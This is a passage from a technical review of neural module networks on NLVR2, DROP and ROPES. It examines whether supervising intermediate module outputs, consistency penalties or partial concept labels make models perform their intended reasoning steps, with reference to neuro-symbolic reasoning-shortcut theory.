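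The size of the improvement depends on how we average the scores. When the team pooled all the examples before computing F1, the flexible counter scored 0.11 and the network with both changes scored 0.38. When they averaged over each use of a module, the scores were 0.39 and 0.55. On that measure, the adding counter scored 0.48, slightly better than the merging counter with either change alone. The flexible counter was worst and the full combination best on all these measures, but the benefit of each change alone is less certain.

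### Word vectors and borrowed labels

Contextual word vectors can also cause steps to merge, as when find[dogs] returns only the black dogs. When the team blanked out the other words, as in the llama example, the step F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33, with average recall rising from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision falling from 0.37 to 0.29. We would expect higher recall if find had stopped skipping the dogs that aren't black, but the module also selected more objects it should have left out. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, presumably because context helps in understanding the sentence.

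The other change was to pretrain find and filter with labels from GQA, a different dataset of questions about images in which people had already marked and named the objects. The team used only questions that need no other steps, such as "Are there any red cars?", and trained the modules to select the marked objects. They then continued training on NLVR2 without labels for the steps. This raised the step F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy, so labels for a module can help even when they come from another task.

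Together the two changes gained 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains, 0.13. This is probably because labels can more easily train `find` to select every dog when its input is "dogs" rather than, in effect, "black dogs".

Even so, 0.47 is only about half the ceiling. Part of the shortfall comes from failures to recognise objects. The best network's average score was 0.71 for find[dogs], but 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin. The relocate module, which moves from an object to a part such as its tongue, scored only 0.21. Its targets cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find. The score falls both when the encoder can't recognise an object and when the find module does the filter module's job, although these are different problems.

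Accuracy falls by 2.5 points from the flexible counter to the best combination, a loss that Subramanian and colleagues describe as minimal. If they measured accuracy on all 5,772 development sentences for which they had programs, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the loss is probably real. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the flexible network is only 21 points above chance, and the network with better steps loses more than a tenth of that margin.

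### Labels for some of the modules on DROP

The text network uses BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, and has its own parser. In some versions, training included programs for 4,000 questions.

| Training of the DROP network | Answer F1 | Step score, all modules (lower is better) | Step score, find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programs, with an unrestricted answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| No programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
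| Programs | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Programs, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Programs and labels for some outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

The version trained on programs but no module outputs has the worst step score in the table, so the modules evidently did not learn what to output from the programs.

The labels in the last row come from the nearest-number rule that Gupta and colleagues devised in 2019. These labels cover only the modules that look up numbers and dates, yet find improved from 13.7 to 7.6 and filter from 16.9 to 10.7. This happened because the number module takes the attention from find and looks up the number that goes with each attended phrase. It can output the lengths of all the touchdowns only if find has put weight on all of them, so a label for the number module also corrects find.

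The F1 score for final answers hardly changed, from 65.3 without these labels to 65.7 with them. A developer who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the labels were not worth adding.

The unrestricted answer module had the opposite effect. It picks the answer span directly from the passage vectors, without finding, filtering or comparing anything. The team added it for questions that no combination of the other modules can express. It raised the answer F1 from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the step score from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the parser chooses this module, the named modules receive no training on that question, and the encoder learns to do all the reasoning internally. Gupta and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such a module would lead the network to bypass the named modules even on questions they could handle.

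### What happens when a module is missing

The program for the longest touchdown is find-max-num(find[touchdown]), in which find should return every touchdown and find-max-num should pick the longest. Without find-max-num, find has to pick the longest touchdown itself to give the right answer. More generally, when a module is missing, training makes the remaining modules do its work. In one example from a network trained without sorting modules, find[touchdown run] missed a two-yard touchdown run.

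The numerical evidence for this mechanism is unclear. Subramanian and colleagues write that without sorting and comparison modules the step score "deteriorates significantly to 8.4", but they do not name the baseline. A score of 8.4 is worse than the 6.5 of the network that had output labels but better than the 11.2 of the network that had programs only, so the sentence can be true only of the comparison with 6.5. That comparison isolates the effect of the missing modules only if the reduced network also had output labels, and the paper doesn't mention any. If it had none, the matching baseline is 11.2, and removing the modules improved the step score. Gupta, one of the same researchers, repeats the figures and wording in the dissertation *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language* (2021) but doesn't resolve the question.

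The mechanism remains plausible, and the missed touchdown is an instance of it, but the 8.4 does not establish it.

### Signals that need no human labels

Some training signals come from assumptions about the text. In their 2019 network, Gupta and colleagues added a loss based on the idea that the number belonging to an event usually stands close to it. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from passage token $i$ to number $j$, and $n_j$ is the position of that number, the loss is

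$$H = -\sum_{i} \ln \sum_{j:\,|n_j - i| \le 10} A_{ij}$$

The extra loss falls as more of the attention goes to numbers within ten tokens. Similar losses cover dates and the relocate module. Adding these losses raised the answer F1 from 57.3 to 73.1 with an older type of recurrent encoder. With BERT, training failed without them. The heuristic output labels had added only about one point.

Gupta and colleagues also pretrained the count module on artificial attention vectors. A program placed zero to nine blocks of attention at random positions, added noise, and recorded the number of blocks as the correct count. The module could thus learn to count before it received any output from the find module. Its training on real questions still remained unstable, which Gupta and colleagues attribute partly to the weak feedback from counting questions.

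Neither signal makes `find` return the right set. The proximity loss is just as low if `find` selects only the longest field goal, because the loss concerns only how the later modules link a phrase to its number.

### Do better steps carry over to new questions?

If the *find* module really finds all the field goals, it should still work when a new program uses its output differently. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on images with three splits of the data. In one, the training programs had at most seven modules and the test programs had more. In another, the training programs had at most one *filter* and the test programs had at least two. In the third, only the test programs combined *filter* with *with-relation*, a module that keeps objects that stand in some relation to others. Networks with better step scores did not consistently do better, and the network with the worst step scores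 tended to do best.

On DROP the result was very different. The team trained the network on questions that ask for a maximum or use "greater than", then tested it on questions that ask for a minimum or use "less than", and supplied the correct programs. The answer F1 was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

The way the modules work can explain the difference on DROP. Suppose the field goals in a game were 20, 31 and 49 yards long. If the find module returns only the 49-yard goal, the model still gets the longest goal right, because it has no other goal to choose from. But it also gives 49 for the shortest, because find-min-num receives only that goal. When the find module is trained with output labels, it passes all three goals to find-min-num, which returns 20.

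The DROP split thus exposes the fault that the labels correct. The image splits make programs longer or combine modules in new ways, and a flexible counter that works from the visual features may handle these changes regardless of what the find module returns. The best image network also still got many intermediate steps wrong, and later steps relied on them. Gupta's dissertation concludes from the DROP result that modules generalise better to new programs when they perform their intended steps. That is reasonable for this kind of change, but the image experiments do not support it as a general rule.

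### Making paired questions agree

A rule or a person has to supply output labels. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues tried to improve the steps on DROP without either, using pairs of questions that share a step. "How many field goals were scored?" and "Who kicked the longest field goal?" both need find[field goal], which should return the same output for both questions on the same paragraph. The outputs often differ because the vectors for "field goal" differ between the two questions. With "longest" in the second question, find can select the longest field goal directly. This happened even though the program included find-max-num, so find can do the sorting even when no module is missing.

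They added a penalty for disagreement. If $A$ and $B$ are the outputs of find for the two questions, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, B) + \mathrm{KL}(B \,\|\, A), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_j A_j \ln \frac{A_j}{B_j}$$

If $A$ gives each of three field goals one third, while $B$ gives the longest 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the penalty is about 3.0. If both give the longest 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the penalty is zero. Agreement therefore lowers the penalty even when both outputs are wrong, so any correction has to come from the answers.

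The pairs came from three sources. A search of the training data found 7,018 pairs with similar wording for the shared step. Templates generated companion questions, mostly of the form "What were the field goals?", for 10,882 questions. A language model wrote another 2,632 questions. The new questions needed no answers, because the penalty compares only the outputs of the find module. Training used the correct program for every original question, but no labels for module outputs.

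With all the pairs, the answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of a black-box model. The step score, where lower is better, improved from 46.3 to 13.0. It fell from 14.3 to 4.4 for the find module, from 21.0 to 5.7 for the filter module, and from 30.6 to 8.3 for the modules that look up numbers and dates. It got slightly worse, from 0.9 to 1.4, for a module that finds an argument such as the kicker of a field goal.

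A smaller experiment helps explain why the pairs worked. It used only questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of something, with companion questions made from templates for some or all of these types.

| Question types with companions | Answer F1, longest and shortest | Answer F1, counting | Step score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest, shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
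| Longest, counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Longest, shortest, counting | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only "longest" and counting questions with companion questions leaves a shortcut. The find module can return just the longest field goal, both for the question about that goal and for its companion, "What were the field goals?" The two outputs then agree, and the answer about the longest goal is right. The companion question can't correct the error because it has no labelled answer. Counting questions do favour the full set, but only through a single number, which was already too weak a signal.

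Questions about the shortest field goal block this shortcut, because the companion must now agree with them as well, and a find that returns only the longest goal gives them the wrong answer. A find that returned just the longest and shortest goals would still satisfy both types of question, which may be why counting remained poor when only these two types had companions. Counting questions also favour including the goals in between. When all three types had companions, F1 on counting rose by 22.6 points. If this account is right, the gain should appear on counting, as it did, so it is better evidence that the steps improved the answers than the rise in both overall scores.

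The penalty also helped on kinds of programs absent from training. F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on questions that combine arithmetic with other steps, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter events before picking the largest or smallest. The black-box model scored 44.1 and 59.3 on the same questions. These test sets were small, and the advantage over the black-box model was statistically significant only when the team supplied the correct programs.

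The step scores of the 2020 and 2021 papers are not comparable, even though the second paper uses the human-marked spans and the cross-entropy measure of the first. Subramanian and colleagues trained on DROP with programs for 4,000 questions and measured answers on its full development set. Gupta and colleagues used a somewhat different set of modules and selected 23,215 questions that these could handle, all with programs. The two groups also seem to have combined the scores differently. The later paper's overall score of 46.3 is higher than any module score in the same table, which suggests a sum over the steps of a question, while the 11.2 in the earlier paper lies within the range of its module scores, as an average would. The scores for find were nearly the same before any remedy, 13.7 in one paper and 14.3 in the other. The gap between 11.2 and 46.3 therefore doesn't show that the later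 network started with steps four times as bad, and the gap between 6.5 and 13.0 doesn't show that output labels work better than pairs.

### A ROPES model trained on answers only

On ROPES, the model of Liu and colleagues shows how much accuracy modules can add without step labels. It starts from RoBERTa's vectors and applies three kinds of module in a fixed order. Select scores each token of a text, applies softmax to the scores, and returns the weighted sum of the token vectors. Chain uses one or more such vectors to attend over another text and also returns a single vector. Predict scores each token of the situation and the question as the start or end of the answer.

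In one of their examples, the question is which category of flowers is more likely to have brightly coloured petals. According to the background, such petals attract animals that spread pollen. In the situation, category A relies on wind and category B on animals. Select is meant to pick out "brightly colored petals" in the question, and Chain to find the passage about pollinators in the background. A second Select summarises the background, and a second Chain looks for the matching facts in the situation, so that Predict can choose category B.

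This model reached 67.8 exact match on the development set and 57.8 on the official test set, compared with 59.7 and 55.4 for the black-box baseline. A version that only chose among the baseline's three best candidates reached 71.4 on the development set and 57.4 on the test set. The first model's gain of 8.1 points on the development set is close to the 8.4 that Ren and colleagues gained in their own folds. The data differ, so we can't compare the two models directly, but a gain of this size evidently does not require labels for the steps.

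Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time.

| Module removed | Loss of EM, main model | Loss of EM, candidate-choosing version |
|---|---|---|
| Select on the question | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Chain from the question to the background | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Select on the background | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Chain to the situation | 2.3 | 5.7 |

Every removal lowered the score, so the modules seem to help accuracy. But a module can help by adding parameters or another route for information, even if it doesn't do what its name suggests. Nobody marked what Select should pick out or compared its weights with a human's choice, so these experiments provide no evidence that the intermediate steps are correct. Removing Select on the background lowers the score least in the main model and most in the other version, so even its contribution to accuracy depends on the model.

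The printed formula for Predict raises a further doubt. It joins the four module outputs, which we can write as one long vector $z$, to the vector $x_k$ of each token, and applies a linear function:

$$s_k = w_z \cdot z + w_x \cdot x_k$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. If the code followed this formula exactly, the modules could not affect the choice of answer, and training on answers could not teach them anything. The code probably has a non-linear layer that the paper leaves out. Otherwise the losses in the table would only reflect variation between training runs. The paper reports averages over three runs but not the spread.

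The outputs also help little in tracing mistakes. In one question, Jimmy has used a drug 42 times and Antonio 52 times, and the background says that tolerance grows with use. The candidate-choosing version wrongly answered that Jimmy has the higher tolerance. Its modules pass on vectors of 1,024 numbers, which don't show whether it misread the rule, missed the numbers or compared them wrongly. Liu and colleagues could only observe from several such errors that the model seems insensitive to numbers and confused by extra people or objects in the situation.

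### Later work on supervising module outputs

Researchers continued to develop output supervision, mainly for images. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, combined two training signals on GQA, where image annotations provide many of the correct intermediate outputs. One is a loss on each module's output, and the other replaces a module's input with the correct one, so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the training of later modules. At each step, the method makes this replacement with a probability that falls during training, so by the end the modules mostly work with each other's real outputs, as they must in use.

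Correct inputs alone gave 54% to 55% accuracy, depending on how the team matched the annotated objects to the detector's boxes. The loss on outputs alone gave 56% to 60%, and both together gave 63%. Correct inputs scored lower partly because feedback from the answer travels backwards through the modules and stops at the first input that the procedure has replaced. The earliest modules therefore learn little from the answer, whereas the loss on outputs reaches them directly.

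Aissa and colleagues report no results for a model trained only on answers, so the total benefit of step labels is unknown. They also examined the intermediate outputs only by showing a few examples. The 63% is an answer score, and on DROP such scores had barely changed when the steps changed a lot. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) still described making modules faithful to their intended concepts as hard.

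Other researchers stopped training the modules together. According to *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025), module networks often needed correct programs or other strong annotations, while newer systems such as ViperGPT and VisProg answer each question by writing a Python program that calls pretrained models. An object detector in such a program has learned to find dogs from labelled pictures of dogs. It isn't retrained on errors in the final answer, so it can't gradually turn into a detector of black dogs. It can still miss a dog, and the program can still call the wrong model or combine the results incorrectly.

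## What a small labelled set teaches the modules, and what it cannot

On DROP, rules and paired questions improved the steps without anyone labelling the correct outputs by hand. For ROPES, Ren and colleagues labelled the correct outputs of 1,074 questions by hand and trained their modules only on those labels. Anything the modules can do on a new passage therefore comes from those labels or from RoBERTa's pretraining.

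### Nine labels for one question

The 1,074 questions are a random sample of about a tenth of the training set. For each question, a person marked six spans and made three two-way judgments, and a script converted these into character positions and binary values. The paper's worked example is a question about whether cell X or cell Z has the larger volume.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| World 1 | "cell X" |
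| World 2 | "cell Z" |
| Effect property | "volume" |
| Cause property | "cell grows" |
| Cause value of world 1 | "two weeks ago" |
| Cause value of world 2 | "one month ago" |
| Comparison | Cell Z has more of the cause |
| Relation | Positive |
| Reasoning | Cell Z has more of the effect |

Even this easy case involved a choice, because the situation also contains the phrase "two extra weeks of growth", which describes cell Z's growth more directly than "one month ago" does. A module that selected the longer phrase would score zero for that step because the two phrases share no words.

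The Reasoning label follows from the labels for Comparison and Relation, so a question has at most eight independent labels. Some questions have fewer, because some of the nine labels have no natural value when a question concerns a single world or fits no type. Such questions made up 14% of the sample that Lin and colleagues classified, so there are probably about 150 among the 1,074. Ren and colleagues do not explain how they handled these.

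### A tenth of the questions, but not a tenth of the annotation

Ren and colleagues also trained the whole system, including the answer network, on the 1,074 questions alone to see how much data the design needs. The last column below gives the combined number of step labels and final answers each system used, assuming the full-data systems trained on four of the five folds.

| System | Questions | EM | F1 | Annotations |
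|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1,074 | 43.1 | 53.9 | 1,074 |
| Five modules, answer chosen by rules | 1,074 | 54.3 | 65.5 | about 10,700 |
| Five modules, answer network | 1,074 | 60.9 | 71.8 | about 10,700 |
| Black box, full data | about 9,200 | 64.0 | 71.1 | about 9,200 |
| Five modules, answer network, full data | about 10,300 | 72.4 | 77.5 | about 18,900 |

With the same 1,074 questions, the modular system scored about 18 points higher than the black box on both measures. Some of this gap may come from finding the candidate answers rather than from reasoning about causes and effects. A system that found both candidates and picked one at random would have an exact match of about 50, so the small-data black box, at 43.1, must often have returned neither. The step labels mark the two worlds, which are usually the two candidates, so they supply the information about candidates that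 this black box lacked.

Ren and colleagues call the small-data modular system competitive with the full-data black box. That is true on F1, where it is 0.7 points ahead, but it is 3.1 points behind on exact match, which is the better guide on ROPES. The results differ because F1 gives partial credit for wrong answers, and the modular system's wrong answers averaged 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the black box.

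The paper also states that the black box "drops dramatically by 32%" with a tenth of the data. The paper's preceding sentence compares F1 scores, but the 32% figure fits the drop in exact match, which fell by about a third, from 64.0 to 43.1. F1 fell by 24%, from 71.1 to 53.9.

The saving disappears if we count annotations. The modular system used 1,074 questions, each with nine labels and an answer, for a total of 10,740 annotations. The full-data black box used about 9,230 answers, so the modular system needed about 16% more annotations to reach roughly the same F1.

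Annotations differ in cost, however. For each ROPES answer, a crowd worker had to invent a question and often a new situation. For a new subject, it might well be cheaper to label 1,074 questions thoroughly than to write 9,200. For ROPES itself, the answers already existed, so the step labels were an extra expense. A fair test would give the black box as many additional questions as workers could write in the time the labelling took, but Ren and colleagues don't report that time. They also tried only one size of labelled set, so their results don't show whether 300 labelled questions would have been enough or 3,000 much better.

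### Why a correct verdict leaves the steps open

Final answers alone would not ensure that the modules learned the same steps. For a question such as "Which village had more people with developmental difficulties?", the answer gives the Reasoning label directly. If the designers had trained Comparison and Relation Classification on that label alone, a pair of modules that reversed every comparison and every relation in the dataset would have exactly the same loss as a correct pair, because the two reversals cancel in the Reasoning module. More questions of this kind would not help, since the losses would be equal on those too.

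Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with fixed logical rules, have a theory of such cases. A network extracts "concepts", meaning intermediate facts such as the module verdicts here, and a rule computes the answer from them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. In their example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. But if an engineer reuses those concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians in an emergency. Similarly, a reversed Relation module would do no harm inside the ROPES model, but it would give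 the wrong answer to anyone who used it separately to find out whether iodized salt raises or lowers the risk of illness.

The theory counts the shortcuts that a task allows. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network outputs in its place, and $\beta$ the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings $\alpha$ that satisfy

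$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

minus one for the correct mapping. (The count covers mappings that always give the same output for the same true combination.)

Comparison and Relation have four combinations, because either world can have more of the cause and the relation can be positive or negative. Two of the four lead to each verdict, so each true combination has two acceptable outputs. This makes $2^4 = 16$ acceptable mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) get the same number for the "exclusive or" of two bits, which is this problem with the answer reversed.

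One of the 15 shortcuts is for Relation Classification to output "positive" for every question while Comparison computes the final verdict alone. This is possible because both modules receive contextual vectors, which may contain information about either step. If each module could respond only to its own fact, only the shortcut that reverses both verdicts would remain.

The 2025 overview also states when correct answers do determine the concepts. Three conditions have to hold:

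- The input fixes the true concepts.
- The true concepts fix the answer.
- A model that hedges between two combinations with different answers is less sure of its answer than if it had committed to one of them.

If no shortcuts then remain, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has the right concepts, given unlimited data. The Reasoning module satisfies the condition on hedging because it adds up the probabilities of the combinations, so the obstacle on ROPES is the number of shortcuts.

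Networks do learn these shortcuts in practice. In the 2023 experiments, three kinds of neuro-symbolic model learned to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, with all eight combinations in the training data. Marconato and colleagues kept 30 models of each kind that were nearly perfect at the task, and all 90 had the wrong concepts. When they forced the models to process each bit separately, none had the wrong concepts. This works because a network that treats every bit alike must reverse all three or none, and reversing all three turns an odd number of ones into an even number, so the answer is wrong. The remedy would be less reliable for the ROPES modules, because ROPES has two steps and reversing both leaves the answer correct.

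Adding a different kind of question could remove the ambiguity. If the dataset also asked "Which village used more iodized salt?", its answer would determine the comparison, and the original question would then determine the relation. Marconato and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. A model trained only on the digits' sums had an F1 of 0% for recognising the individual digits, compared with 37.6% for one trained only on their products and 99.8% for one trained on both.

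### What partial labels settle

Step labels reduce the count by fixing the correct output for the combinations they cover. The next table shows this for Comparison and Relation, assuming that training always includes the correct verdicts.

| Step labels | Shortcuts if a module can use both facts | Shortcuts if each module uses only its own fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 |
| On one of the four combinations | 7 | 0 |
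| On two | 3 | 0 |
| On three | 1 | 0 |
| On all four | 0 | 0 |

Labelling both steps adds no information beyond labelling one, because only one comparison is possible once the verdict and the relation are known.

This suggests a way to label ROPES with less work. The relation comes from the background passage, and the training set has only 513 backgrounds. Even at three relations each, about 1,500 relation labels would cover them all. Together with the published answers, these labels would determine the comparison for most training questions, after a correction for whether a question asks for "more" or "less". People would still have to mark the spans, and questions outside the usual pattern would need separate treatment.

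The table makes labelling look easier than it is, because it treats all questions with the same combination as one case. A real network can get a negative relation right in a question about iodized salt and wrong in one about acid rain. Marconato and colleagues point out in the overview that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for all possible combinations of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong. An earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), likewise found that labels greatly reduce the number of shortcuts but that eliminating all of them takes a substantial number of labels.

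Experiments with partial labels have had mixed results. In one of the 2023 tests, the task is to add two handwritten digits, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. DeepProbLog, which puts a layer of probabilistic logic on top of a neural network, reached an answer F1 of 85% but a digit F1 of 0.1%. Adding some digit labels changed neither score noticeably. When Marconato and colleagues also penalised the network for not spreading its predictions over all the digits, the digit F1 rose to 88%.

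Labels alone had a larger effect on a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. They raised the concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the F1 for the car's actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The intermediate steps became more accurate while the answers became slightly worse, as in the image experiments of Subramanian and colleagues.

By comparison, Ren and colleagues used many labels. Every labelled question has all nine, and a random sample of 1,074 questions almost certainly includes many examples of each of the four combinations. If the modules had consistently reversed both verdicts, they would have contradicted hundreds of labels, and accuracies of about 84% on the two steps confirm that this did not happen. It is still unclear how well the modules handle causes and passages that the labels did not cover.

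### "Not smoking" and the direction of a label

In the lung-cancer question about Steve, who does not smoke, and Bill, who does, an annotator could correctly mark either "not smoking" or "smoking" as the cause.

| Source of the outputs | Cause | Who has more of it | Relation to lung cancer | Who has the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible labelling | "not smoking" | Steve | Negative | Bill |
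| Another possible labelling | "smoking" | Bill | Positive | Bill |
| The model | "not smoking" | Bill | Negative | Steve |

The model took its cause and relation from the first labelling and its comparison from the second. This combination makes a single reversal, so the answer is wrong.

The direction of a Comparison label therefore depends on how the cause is worded. The 1,074 labels can determine that direction if the annotators worded causes consistently. The paper's labelling instructions have no rule for causes phrased as negations, and Ren and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators. Suppose that half the annotators chose "smoking" in such passages and half chose "not smoking". The losses for Comparison and Relation would then be lowest when both modules output 0.5, and the Reasoning module would rate the two men equally likely to have the higher risk, although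 all the annotators would have agreed that it was Bill.

The driving experiment had a similar problem with its labels. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotations marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent. The models learned to mark them as absent too, and supervision did not repair the concepts for left turns as it did for the other actions.

### Passages the modules had probably seen

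A labelled set is most valuable if what the modules learn from it carries over to new passages. The evidence for this on ROPES is weaker than the cross-validation suggests. Ren and colleagues sampled the labelled questions at random, and the counts in Liu and colleagues work out at about 21 training questions per background. If the questions are spread evenly, the chance that a background has at least one labelled question is

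$$1 - (1 - 0.098)^{21.3} \approx 0.89$$

so up to 89% of the training backgrounds, or about 457 of the 513, were represented in the labelled set. An uneven spread would lower this figure. The same calculation for situations, with nearly eight questions each, gives up to 55%.

In each fold, the answer network was tested on backgrounds it had not been trained on. The modules, however, were apparently trained once on all the labelled questions and reused unchanged in every fold, so their training data probably included the backgrounds of about three quarters of the test questions. The remaining quarter comes from the official development set and from the few training backgrounds without labels. This is an inference from the published description, since the paper doesn't report the overlap.

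The cause property and the relation belong to the background, so a module could partly memorise them when the background was familiar. Familiarity would help less with the comparison, because it depends on the situation, which was less often familiar.

The overlap matters most for the claim that a tenth of the data is enough. The small-data modular system had probably trained on most of the test backgrounds, while the full-data black box had trained on none, so their F1 scores of 71.8 and 71.1 come from unequal conditions. The comparison with the small-data black box is fairer, because both systems trained on the same questions. That black box scored only 43.1 exact match with the same overlap, so the overlap can't fully explain the modular system's success.

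A clean test would retrain the modules for each fold on only the labelled questions whose backgrounds are in the training parts. Each fold would have about 860 labelled questions for training and about 200 for measuring the steps on new backgrounds. Training the modules took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, so five runs would have taken less than four hours. A stricter test would also hold out one of the seven writers. A simpler alternative would be to check that none of the development questions' 51 backgrounds appears in the training set, then report separate scores for those questions, which had different writers and no step labels.

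### Errors that more labels would not remove

Ren and colleagues examined 200 questions that their system answered wrongly and separated the errors caused by module mistakes from those caused by questions that don't suit the design. They don't report how many errors were of each kind, so we can't calculate how much accuracy better modules could add.

The module mistakes were mainly wrong worlds, wrong cause values and wrong comparisons. More labels could plausibly reduce these, especially if people chose the questions to target them. For example, the model compared the two lakes when the question was about two days. To avoid this mistake, it needs to learn that different questions about one situation can involve different worlds. Random sampling rarely provides such examples. If the labels are spread evenly across situations, only about one situation in six has two or more labelled questions,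 and many of those pairs will involve the same worlds. Labelling contrasting pairs of questions about the same situation would address this error directly.

For other mistakes, there may be no correct label for a module to learn from. Ren and colleagues classify the error on the marathon question as a wrong cause value, but the situation does not mention whether Greg warmed up, so it is unclear which words an annotator should mark for him.

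The questions that don't suit the design fall into three groups.

Some questions depend on knowledge that the background lacks. One background describes only how fish reproduce, and the question is whether fertilisation in a group of sea creatures that are not fish, such as whales, takes place inside or outside the mother's body. The modules compared the fish with the other creatures, and the system answered "Group A", which was not one of the two options. A reader needs to know that whales are mammals and how mammals reproduce, which no label on this passage could supply.

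Other questions involve a world that the situation does not mention. In one example, Mathew trains at the gym five times a week and Damen never goes. The question is whether Mathew's strength will increase or decrease if an injury keeps him away for three months. Answering it requires comparing Mathew now with Mathew after the break, but the modules compared him with Damen, and the system answered "Mathew". World Detection can only select words in the situation, and no words there describe the injured Mathew. The module would need a different design, for example one that can also select words from the question.

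The third group requires arithmetic. In the question about the speed of sound, the reader has to subtract 343 from 1,480, and no module subtracts. Even if annotators marked the two speeds perfectly in a thousand such questions, the Reasoning module would still output only which channel has more of something.

Labels for these questions might even do harm. If the annotators chose the closest available values, the modules would have learned from labels that do not describe their steps. Gupta and colleagues found a related effect on DROP, where questions that no module could express made the existing modules worse.

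### Getting more from fewer labels

Newer methods, mostly for images, learn more from small sets of concept labels. Many of them use concept-bottleneck models, which first predict named properties, such as "red" and "round", and then compute the class from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a range from full concept labels to none, in which more labels make the concepts more trustworthy but require more labour.

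The largest gains come from Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who used a single labelled example per concept. Their network turns each input into a vector $z$, and the average vector of the labelled examples of concept $c$ becomes its prototype $\mu_c$. The probability of a concept depends on the distance to its prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

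When a network classifies unlabelled images by their distance from labelled examples, a labelled 4 affects every prediction, whereas in an ordinary network it affects the loss only for that example. With this method, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on a version of the digit-sum test and from 25% to 94% on a set of logic puzzles about shapes. Marconato and colleagues had found that ordinary digit labels hardly helped the same system on that kind of digit-sum test, so how a method uses labels can matter more than how many it has.

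The theoretical guarantee for prototypes assumes that the examples of each concept form a separate cluster. Handwritten fours look alike, but it is less clear that examples of negative relations do. The passages about iodized salt and about warming up both describe something that prevents a problem, but a text encoder might well place them far apart because one concerns diet and the other sport. The method suits the span steps even less, because nearly every background has a different cause, so a prototype of "the cause" would have to represent a role in the passage.

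*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained model that relates images to text. Such models can label concepts without human help, but the labels are often wrong. The method keeps the model's image vectors and attaches a few expert labels to them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts similar values for nearby points and estimates its own uncertainty, then extends those labels to the other images. With as little as 1% of the data labelled by experts, the concepts were more accurate than those of systems that rely on the pretrained model's own labels, and accuracy rose steadily as experts labelled more. For images without human labels, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) instead derives approximate concept labels from similarity. It is designed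 for datasets with as little as a tenth of the concept labels.

Evidence on text is closer to the ROPES case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) on the internal activations of four language models to detect environmental, social and governance content. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and content, the probe matched with 100 labels a rival method that used 1,000, although three of those seven results were within the normal variation between runs. With 250 labels, it matched the rival in nine. So a few hundred labels can be enough to recognise a fixed concept in text when the underlying language model is good. But governance means the same thing in every document, whereas the cause in ROPES changes with each passage and the effect can change with each question.

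Final accuracy is a poor way to judge such methods. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 85% accuracy on a task with 100 image classes after replacing the concept names with random strings, because the layers that produced and read the "concepts" could pass on any information useful for classification. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that concepts with unclear meaning also make a model harder to debug, and easier debugging was one of the main reasons for building ROPES models from modules.

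What gets labelled also matters. Debole and colleagues use their Gaussian process's uncertainty to choose which concepts an expert should label next, which made each label more useful. Ren and colleagues gave every sampled question the same nine labels, although World Detection already scored above 83 F1 and the cause property only 57.6. With the same 9,666 labels, they could have marked fewer worlds and many more causes, including the negated ones.

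## Whether the answer depends on the module outputs

Step scores compare module outputs with human labels, so they can't show whether the final answer depends on those outputs. In the ROPES model it may not, because the answer network reads the original question and situation along with the modules' sentence, and so could give an answer that contradicts the sentence. Ren and colleagues don't report changing a module output to see whether the answer changed, but their scores allow some inferences.

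### What the answer network could do alone

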